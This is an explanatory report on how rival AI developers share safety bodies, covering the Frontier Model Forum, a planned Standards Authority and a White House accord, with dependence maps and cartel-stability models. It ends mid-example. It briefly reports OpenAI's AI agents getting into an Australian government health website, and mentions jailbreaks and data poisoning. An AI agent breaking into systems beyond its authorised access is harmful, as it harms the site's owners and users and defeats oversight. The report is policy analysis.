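# Keeping shared safety bodies together when competing AI developers depend on one another unequally

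## The safety bodies AI developers share, and what makes one stable

A shared safety body is an organisation or standing agreement through which competing companies share safety information, set safety rules or check one another. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers have run such bodies for decades. The oldest one among AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, dates only from 2023. In September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord with the White House, and three of them have been planning another body to write common standards.

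Most of the companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon also take part, as does Nvidia, whose chips most of the others use. These companies compete for the same customers and staff while buying from, selling to and investing in one another. Some could manage without their rivals far more easily than their rivals could without them, and some have much more to lose than others if a government or a large customer turns hostile. A body that treats them all as equals may therefore bind some much more strongly than others.

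### Why rivals share a safety body

An accident at one developer can lead to new rules for all of them. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents (models that operate software to carry out tasks on their own) got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November the Australian government released the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for every frontier company that wishes to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the proposed duties, which include independent evaluation of models and rapid notice of incidents, with a new regulator to enforce them. Anthropic, Google and Meta would answer to the same regulator as OpenAI, even if their own records were clean. The timing does not prove that the incident led to the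 proposed law, and the rules do not yet have a starting date.

A developer that holds back a finished model for a month of testing bears the whole loss from the delay, because customers who want the new capability now will buy it from a rival. Everyone shares the benefit, which is a smaller chance of an accident that brings suspicion on the whole industry. This tempts developers to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any themselves. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, he wanted companies to work together on it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*. Each company could slow down by itself at any time, but it could not ensure by itself that doing so wouldn't just help its competitors.

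Some safety knowledge is also more useful when rivals share it. A prompt that tricks one company's model into helping with a weapon may well work on another's, so the company that finds it first can spare the others an accident by telling them, usually without losing many sales. This kind of cooperation is the easiest to start, and AI developers started with it.

### The Frontier Model Forum: sharing information

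Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on safety research, technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support good practice in the industry. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

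For its first year and a half, the Forum had a mandate to pass sensitive information between companies but no formal agreement for doing so. It tried the idea on a small scale, for example by helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). Over the same period, it worked with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what the firms could tell one another and what legal protection they would need. This work led to an agreement that all the member firms signed. The Forum announced it on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

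The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupt examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might, for example, share what it knows about a group of attackers and their methods. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting without human direction. The agreement excludes ordinary commercial information, and at first it also excluded companies that were not members.

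The agreement is voluntary, and a company can remain in good standing while contributing almost nothing. The Forum describes the agreement as enabling signatories to share, not requiring them to. Nothing in the published description obliges a member to report a particular flaw by a particular date, or to repair its own model after a warning from someone else.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any company does so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that members had successfully shared information of the agreed kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says they had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. This is the Forum's own account, and it gives no numbers. The Forum has not published how many items members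 shared, which firms supplied them or how often a warning led to a repair. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of items each member supplied without helping attackers, and this would help show whether all the firms contribute or a few supply the rest.

The same report set out plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels to governments. In May 2026 the Forum published an issue brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, the latest publication on the subject listed on its *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Forum is moving towards sharing more kinds of report with more recipients, but recipients still have no duty to act on what they receive.

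### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI: common standards

A standards body would require more of its members, because they would all have to do the same things in the same way. The present plan dates from July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new organisation to test the most advanced models before their release. About a month earlier, according to TechCentral, the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had shown that the US government could switch off a leading system overnight.

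Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under government oversight. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry runs or pays for and that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without backing in law. According to TechCentral's summary of the proposal, AI companies would fund the new body and the US government would back it. Its board would include technical experts, most of them independent, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Frontier laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The rules would apply to frontier models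 from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis also expected companies to want their models tested, because being tested would mark a laboratory as important.

Within a day or so, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal, Musk more guardedly than the others. Amodei agreed with its direction but not its design. In a June 2026 essay, he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. So the laboratories wanted common tests but disagreed about who should be able to block their models.

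OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing Hassabis's idea with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted a body with federal oversight, but that version had stalled. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

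According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same report, the authority would support third-party testing of models before release. It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. It would also run a system for certifying independent auditors, so that a company could not meet an audit requirement by hiring a lenient auditor.

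Much was undecided. The working group had not settled whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the work ahead. The group also had no fixed membership rules, although it did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. It was considering well-known people for the leading posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached some of them. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the sponsors had not set out any enforcement powers. That is a large gap for a body modeled on FINRA, because FINRA's rules have the backing of US law.

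Despite the amount of coverage, most of the evidence for this comes from a single article with anonymous sources, which Stan's own outlet had not independently verified. The on-the-record evidence is OpenAI's statement that the three companies were working on the idea. One news aggregator carried a claim that the authority had formally launched in October 2026, but no known announcement from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic supports it. As of early December 2026, the authority is best regarded as a plan with three sponsors, a provisional name and a target date.

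Some critics would object to the plan even if it worked as intended. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who gets to write them. In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation that may not solve anything. That is a reason to judge these bodies by what their members do differently after joining.

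### The White House accord: controls inside each company

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's preferred term for AI in general. Six executives signed it: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

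The text is only 308 words long. Each company commits to running internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and for models breaking into systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team will check that the controls work, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which makes the accord a shared body rather than a set of identical promises by six separate companies.

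The Center for AI Safety thought the four commitments added little to what frontier companies had already promised, and that the regular meetings might matter more, partly because of what they could mean under competition law. The clause also gives the six signatories a task much like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning to give their own authority. If both go ahead, two groups with overlapping membership will be writing standards for the same models, and a company that dislikes one group's rule may look for a more lenient one from the other.

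The accord leaves each signatory to decide most of the detail of what its commitments require. It establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. Six companies could each hire a different auditor to ask different questions, and all would have kept their commitments. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable, although the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

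Some deadlines came later. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and on 3 December members of the task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to the resulting White House statement, relayed by CNA (2026), each company is to have formed its internal team, hired its external auditor and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

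These deadlines are the first part of the accord that an outsider could check, for example by confirming that a company has hired an auditor by December 31. The minimum standards are internal, so a company may meet its January deadline with low standards that it wrote itself. The board review is only an aim, although it is the one step at which somebody with authority over management would look at the results.

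Some joint pledges do not create a shared body. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that the Ditchley Foundation, a British-based non-profit, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. As LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the principles are a statement of common purpose. Unless the signatories also meet, exchange information or inspect one another under the principles, they have no shared body that a member could leave.

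The table sets out how the main companies stood towards the three arrangements in early December 2026.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Sponsor | Signed |
| Google | Founder | Sponsor | Signed |
| OpenAI | Founder | Sponsor | Signed |
| Microsoft | Founder | No reported role | Did not sign |
| Meta | Joined 2024 | Not expected in the first assessments | Signed |
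| Amazon | Joined 2024 | No reported role | Did not sign |
| xAI | Outside in July 2026 | No reported role | Signed |
| Nvidia | No reported membership | No reported role | Signed |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. xAI takes part only in the accord, so if it withdrew, it would be in none of the three arrangements. Meta could leave the accord and still receive warnings through the Forum.

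### What makes a body stable

A body is stable if its members stay, its rules keep their force, and it survives a shock or re-forms after one. It can do well on one of these tests while doing badly on another.

Whether members stay is the easiest sign of stability to observe and the easiest to over-read, because members will stay almost indefinitely in a body that places no burden on them. The Forum grew from four members to six, which counts in its favour. But a company that left a voluntary sharing agreement would lose useful warnings and save almost no effort, so the growth is weak evidence that the same six would stay under rules that delayed their products.

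A rule has force as long as it leads members to do things they would not otherwise do. Suppose that five developers agree to give every new model to an outside tester 30 days before release. In the first year, all five comply. In the second, one of them is racing a competitor to launch and hands over its model only three days before release. The body notes the lapse and does nothing. By the third year, none of the five gives the tester more than a week. All five still pay their dues, attend meetings and call themselves members, so someone following the body's announcements would not be able to tell that its main rule had lost its force.

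The example also shows how keeping members can conflict with enforcing rules. If the body had punished the late developer, that developer might have left. Letting the matter pass kept all five members, but it showed the other four that breaking the rule might go unpunished. Anyone designing such a body has to decide how to balance membership against enforcement, and the answer depends on how much each member would lose if the body dissolved.

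Survival is harder to judge in advance, because it can be seen only after a shock such as a serious accident, a change of government policy, a lawsuit, or the departure of a large member. A body that has never faced one may be robust or just lucky. Re-formation, in which some or all members return to a changed version of a body that has split or closed, counts as a pass if the new version can still do the work. The planned authority is a weak example, because its three sponsors were rebuilding only a design. When the version with federal oversight stalled, they went on without that oversight, which might have given the authority's rules force.

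A company's dependence on other members and its exposure to outsiders strongly affect how it will behave under these strains. Dependence is how much a company needs something another company controls, and how hard it would be to get elsewhere. A company that rents its computing power from a fellow member, for example, will hesitate to leave a safety body they share. Exposure is what a member stands to lose if an outsider, such as a government, customer or investor, decides to punish it. A company that relies on government contracts may leave the body if the government asks it to.

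## Mapping who depends on whom

A dependence map records how much each member of a safety body depends on each of the others. The people designing a body should draw the map before they write its rules or allocate votes, because a member that can stop selling chips to another has more power than that member even if their votes are equal.

### What to measure

The usual starting point is the sociologist Richard Emerson's article *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things B controls, and falls with how easily A can get them outside the relationship. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B:

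P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Under this definition, power belongs to a relationship, not to a company. A chip maker may have great power over a laboratory that has no other supplier and very little over one that has four. Each pair of companies therefore needs two figures, A's dependence on B and B's dependence on A. If both are high, a break would hurt both companies badly and neither has an advantage. If only A's dependence is high, the relationship is asymmetric, and B can make demands that A could not.

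Emerson gave no unit of dependence, so a map has to use stand-ins, such as the share of a company's supply that comes from one source or the number of months it would take to replace that source. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye explained in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) why both are necessary. They distinguished sensitivity, which is the harm a cut-off does before the company has adjusted, from vulnerability, which is the harm that remains afterward. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are about equally sensitive to a price rise, but one that can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost is much less vulnerable than one that can't.

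Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show what sensitivity can look like for an AI developer. The company buys most of its computing power long in advance, and pays more per unit for short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says these short-term purchases turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third. Anthropic made them because of a shortage, and no supplier was reported to have cut it off.

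### Drawing the map

The work goes in this order:

1. List the things members get from one another. For AI developers these are mainly computing power, capital, access to customers, and revenue.
2. For each pair, write down the amount and what share it makes up of the company's total. A laboratory that buys $10 billion of computing from a rival might depend on it for a tenth of its supply or for all of it.
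3. Write down the alternatives, whether they have spare capacity, and how long a switch would take.
4. Estimate the loss in the first month of a cut-off, and then the loss that would remain once a replacement was running.
5. Repeat the exercise in the other direction, since a supplier may badly need a large customer.
6. Put governments, outside customers and outside investors on a separate sheet. These are sources of exposure, and the body's rules do not bind them.
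7. Date every figure, and write "undisclosed" where there is none, so that nobody mistakes a gap for a zero.

Whether one of Anthropic's large computing suppliers is also a fellow member depends on the body. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic but did not sign the White House accord. SpaceX, through xAI, signed the accord, as Anthropic did, but was not in the Forum in July 2026. Google would be the only one of these suppliers among the three sponsors of the planned Standards Authority.

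### Where the figures come from

The best single source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes the three big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times.

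Even good figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google was $111 billion in an early draft, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in the amended version a week later, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Sources also differ on the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives $895.4 billion, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion.

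Some figures that seem to conflict can be reconciled. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic so far, with $20 billion to come, while Hindustan Times reports $18 billion so far and $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so Hindustan Times is probably counting a $5 billion instalment as already paid. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) also cites Amazon's quarterly report for the $18 billion figure.

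The suppliers' accounts are less helpful. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that Google and Amazon include their Anthropic contracts only within larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus lists its contract separately. US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, though not to name it. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of a little over $400 billion in 2025, so a customer could spend more than $35 billion a year there without Alphabet having to report it.

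OpenAI is harder to map because its accounts are not public. It filed confidentially for a listing, then postponed it to 2027. Its entries below come mostly from an October 2025 joint statement with Microsoft and a contract with Amazon announced a few days later. Both sources are more than a year old, and OpenAI's fundraising in 2026 has probably reduced Microsoft's percentage stake. The entries for Meta, Nvidia and older government contracts also come from earlier company reports and announcements, so they need checking against the latest annual reports.

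The following table covers dependence among the eight companies, treating all of them as possible members of one body.

| Company | Computing power from the others | Stakes the others hold in it | Sales to or through the others | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $121.3bn from Google, $110.0bn from Amazon, $44.9bn from Microsoft; up to $120.5bn from SpaceX | Amazon about 9%, Google at least 6.6%; also Microsoft and Nvidia | 48% of first-half revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | June–Nov 2026 |
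| OpenAI | $250bn from Microsoft, $38bn from Amazon | Microsoft about 27% | Microsoft resells its models; share undisclosed | Oct–Nov 2025 |
| Google | Mostly its own chips, some from Nvidia | None significant | Anthropic's minimum of $121.3bn, to 2033 | Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft | Many Nvidia chips | None significant | OpenAI about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts; Anthropic at least $44.9bn | Dec 2025; Nov 2026 |
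| Amazon | Its own chips and Nvidia's | None significant | Anthropic at least $110.0bn, to 2036; OpenAI $38bn | Nov 2025; Nov 2026 |
| Meta | Nvidia chips; a reported cloud contract with Google | None significant | None reported | Aug 2025 |
| xAI/SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Google, an investor since 2015 | Anthropic, about $3.1bn a month at full delivery | Oct 2026 |
| Nvidia | Its own chips | None significant | Chips to most of the others; largest customers unnamed | Early 2026 |

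The large sums in the computing column represent different kinds of commitment. Anthropic owes its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than it promised Amazon, it must pay the difference. These contracts secure supply but make leaving expensive, because Anthropic would have to pay the old and new suppliers at once. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can leave that contract early.

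The second table covers exposure to outsiders. It includes the share of revenue that comes from frontier models, because customers can punish a company for delaying a release only to the extent that it depends on that revenue.

| Company | Revenue from frontier models | Governments | Customers and investors | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly all | Risk of hostile procurement decisions and selective enforcement | Five largest customers about 25% of revenue; listed in November | Sept–Nov 2026 |
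| OpenAI | Nearly all, but no public accounts | Pentagon contract worth up to $200m | Private investors; listing postponed | July 2025; Oct 2026 |
| Google | Undisclosed | Similar Pentagon contract; part of a $9bn Pentagon cloud programme | Mainly advertisers | Dec 2022; July 2025 |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Part of the same cloud programme | Mainly business customers | Dec 2022 |
| Amazon | Undisclosed | Part of the same cloud programme | Shoppers, sellers and cloud customers | Dec 2022 |
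| Meta | Undisclosed | Regulation of its social networks | Advertisers, about 98% of revenue | 2024 |
| xAI/SpaceX | A part of SpaceX's revenue | NASA and Pentagon launches; xAI's Pentagon contract worth up to $200m | Listed in June | July 2025; June 2026 |
| Nvidia | Little directly, but its chip sales depend on model developers | Export licences, whose tightening led to a $4.5bn charge in one quarter | A few very large buyers | April 2025 |

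Anthropic and OpenAI stand out in both tables because they rent their computing power from competitors and have no other large business to support them if a model is late. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could fall months behind on a model and still collect most of their revenue from advertising, software, shopping or cloud services. A delay would still cost them money, since they are spending heavily on AI, but it is much less likely to threaten their survival.

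Developers' exposure to governments goes well beyond the contracts in the table. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report relaying Politico, says Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations and unfavourable treatment in procurement. The company had already had a dispute with the Pentagon. A government order can also affect customers directly. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* recalls that when Anthropic was ordered in the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models, the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone.

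Anthropic has become somewhat less dependent on its largest customers. Two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest still brought in about a quarter.

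### One pair in numbers: Anthropic and Google

Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and owns part of the company. These four ties need separate treatment because Anthropic could replace some much faster than others.

**Computing power.** Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs (chips Google designs for AI), Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It gives no split between them by number or by electrical capacity, so money has to stand in for supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. The estimate spreads each contract evenly over its term, except the SpaceX contract, which it takes at the full monthly rate. The same method gives these approximate figures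 for each supplier:

| Supplier | Total in the October filing | Cost per year | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | $37bn | 36% |
| Broadcom, leasing out Google's TPUs | $161.2bn | $32bn | 31% |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | $16bn | 15% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | $11bn | 11% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | $7bn | 7% |

Google's share is therefore 15% counting only what Google itself sells, and nearly half counting every TPU. The lower figure better indicates what Google could withhold now, since Broadcom leases out the other machines. The higher figure matters more over several years, because Google designs the chips that would replace those machines. Counting smaller contracts would reduce both percentages a little.

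A careful map would record both dollars and gigawatts, because money is only a rough guide to computing power. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom together, which makes the two routes look about equal. In dollars per year, however, the TPU contracts are more than four times the size of Amazon's. Part of the gap may arise because Amazon's dollar figure is a minimum and its gigawatt figure is a maximum.

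Replacing Google would probably take Anthropic more than a year, because it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and expects moving its workloads to be "costly" and "time-consuming". Its other suppliers and its experience with four kinds of chip would help. But an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power, permits and a connection. Only the second kind could fill a sudden gap, and most of it is already taken.

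At the average rate, Google's own contract would come to roughly $16–23 billion of computing over 12 to 18 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford replacements even at a high premium, if anyone had them to sell. If nobody did, it would have to ration its computing. At most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. If that proportion held, Anthropic could absorb a 15% loss by cutting research and training. Its customers might notice nothing at first, but its later models would be weaker. If Anthropic lost every TPU, it would have about 27% of its former computing power left for everything else after serving its customers, down from 73% now.

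Amazon, Google and Microsoft together handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google's share is undisclosed. If Google stopped selling Claude, some buyers would go to Anthropic directly or to another cloud, so the lasting loss would be smaller than the immediate one. Anthropic might save money on those who bought directly, because the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of sales they handled in 2025, by Reuters' calculation in Business Standard. Cash would be a more urgent problem, because the cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of Anthropic's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025, and a dispute could delay those payments.

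**Capital.** Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed $20 billion more, tied to performance targets. Anthropic needs this money less than it did, given its cash and the proceeds of its November listing. But according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A shared safety rule that delayed a model could in principle make Anthropic miss a target and lose funding from Google, a rival that had voted for the rule.

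Google depends on Anthropic for revenue. Anthropic's amended minimum payment of $121.3 billion averages about $16.5 billion a year, which equals 4% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, or 28% of its cloud division's roughly $59 billion. The payments will make up a smaller share of revenue if Google keeps growing. Anthropic would still owe the money if it left, unless Google had seriously breached the contract. Even if the payments stopped, Google could use the capacity for Gemini or rent it to someone else, as long as computing power stays scarce.

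Google has a larger reason to keep Anthropic healthy. At the offer price, Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google over $10 billion, or more than seven months of the average payments. The stake gives Google little direct say in Anthropic's decisions, because strategic partners mostly hold a class of non-voting shares, and thezvi lists Google among the holders of that class. On the map, the stake therefore counts mostly as Google's dependence on Anthropic.

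On balance, Anthropic needs Google more than Google needs Anthropic, and the difference would be greatest in the first year or so after a break. It would narrow as Anthropic found other suppliers, though it might widen again if Google's chips improved faster than other suppliers' chips. A threat by Google to cut off supply is less credible than it would seem from the computing figures alone, because cutting off supply would damage Google's investment in Anthropic, which is worth several years of Anthropic's payments.

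By the same arithmetic, Anthropic and SpaceX deserve at least as much attention. SpaceX would be Anthropic's largest supplier by yearly cost at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic could be short of capacity for nine to 15 months at its usual pace of buying, while SpaceX would lose a customer paying about $3.1 billion a month. Both companies signed the White House accord, so the accord's map should include this contract and the dates when its initial periods end.

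### What the missing figures prevent

Anthropic does not disclose how much computing power it gets from each supplier, so Google's share can be estimated only from the value of contracts. The estimate ranges from 15% to nearly half, depending on whether it includes the TPUs that Broadcom leases out. That range is too wide for setting voting weights or fees, but it is enough to show that Google can seriously harm Anthropic and that Anthropic would probably survive.

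The identities of Anthropic's five largest customers also matter, because cloud companies buy Claude for their own use as well as selling it to others. If one of them is among the five, the second table counts some of Anthropic's dependence on a fellow member as exposure to outsiders.

The largest gap in the data on Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta is their revenue from frontier models. Without it, nobody outside these companies can calculate what a month's delay would cost them, or compare that cost with what Anthropic would lose. Information about contract terms is also incomplete. Summaries of Anthropic's contracts explain when Anthropic may leave, but give much less detail on whether a supplier may deliver late or serve its own models first during a shortage. A supplier with either right could put pressure on a fellow member of a safety body without cancelling a contract.

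A safety body could close some of these gaps by asking each member to report its dependence on the others to an independent accountant, in broad bands such as under 10%, 10–25% and over 25% of supply. The accountant would tell the members only which pairs had crossed an agreed threshold. The members would need legal advice first, since they are competitors and the figures are commercially sensitive. They would also have to repeat the reporting at least once a year, and whenever a large contract changed or a member published a new prospectus.

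## Testing whether each member gains by staying

A dependence map shows how badly the members of a safety body could hurt one another, but not whether any of them would want to leave. To decide whether to leave, a company has to compare what it gets as a member with what it would get outside. This comparison is hard because the body may behave differently once the company has gone.

### The two stability conditions

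The standard test comes from the economics of cartels. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and produce less to raise the price. The members lose sales by doing this, while the remaining firms can sell as much as they like at the higher price. Although a cartel harms its customers and a safety body is meant to protect the public, members of both have a reason to free ride.

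Let M(k) be what each member gets when the body has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. A body is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving:

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining:

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

The first condition uses k − 1 because a member's departure would leave only k − 1 members. A member thinking of leaving should therefore consider what an outsider would earn with k − 1 members, rather than what today's outsiders earn from the restraint of k members. George Stigler had argued that cartels tend to fall apart because outsiders earn more than members. d'Aspremont and colleagues agreed that outsiders earn more, but pointed out that a departure also lowers the price, so the departing firm can lose more from the lower price than it gains from extra sales.

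They then proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form a stable cartel. The proof starts with a single member and adds outsiders one at a time, as long as the next one would gain by joining. Each larger cartel must be internally stable, since the newcomer gained by joining and every other member is in the same position. The process stops when no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders are left.

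A member can gain very little by staying. In the worked example, the only stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With five firms, and under the example's assumptions about demand and costs, each member of that cartel earns a profit of about 0.137 and each outsider earns 0.151. A member that left would earn 0.136, so it stays for a gain of about 1%.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. There are far fewer AI developers than countries, which helps, but their existing shared bodies also lack an outside enforcer.

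### Five equal firms

Suppose five firms each decide whether to hold a model back for an extra month of testing. Holding back costs a firm 1 unit (say, $100 million) and gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 0.4 units, because an accident anywhere in the industry becomes less likely.

A firm that held its model back alone would lose 0.6 overall, so none does. The members of a body decide together, and they hold their models back only if their total benefit from each model held back is at least the 1 that its developer gives up. That total is 0.8 with two members, so they do nothing, and 1.2 with three, so they act.

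| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | No outsiders | 1.6 |

A body of three is stable. A member that left would get nothing, because the other two would stop restraining themselves, and an outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Bodies of four and five are unstable because a member would gain by leaving while the rest continued their restraint. The combined payoff is higher with all five as members (5.0) than with three members and two outsiders (3.0), but each developer would prefer to be one of the two outsiders.

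Having no body is also stable, because no firm gains by being the first or second to sign. To start one, at least three firms have to sign together, for instance under an agreement that takes effect only with the third signature. Each member gains only 0.2 by staying, so an outside penalty on membership of more than 0.2 would break the body up.

Three is the smallest membership whose joint benefit covers the cost of an act, and that minimum would be four if each act gave every firm 0.3. So the fact that the planned Standards Authority has three sponsors is no evidence that it has reached a stable size. The test is whether two of its sponsors would carry on if the third left.

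### Three unequal firms and a side payment

In the next example, three firms benefit unequally from restraint. Each act of restraint still costs 1, but it is worth 0.7 to firm A, 0.6 to firm B and only 0.25 to firm C. A hostile regulator might be able to ruin A and B, while C might have a large business elsewhere.

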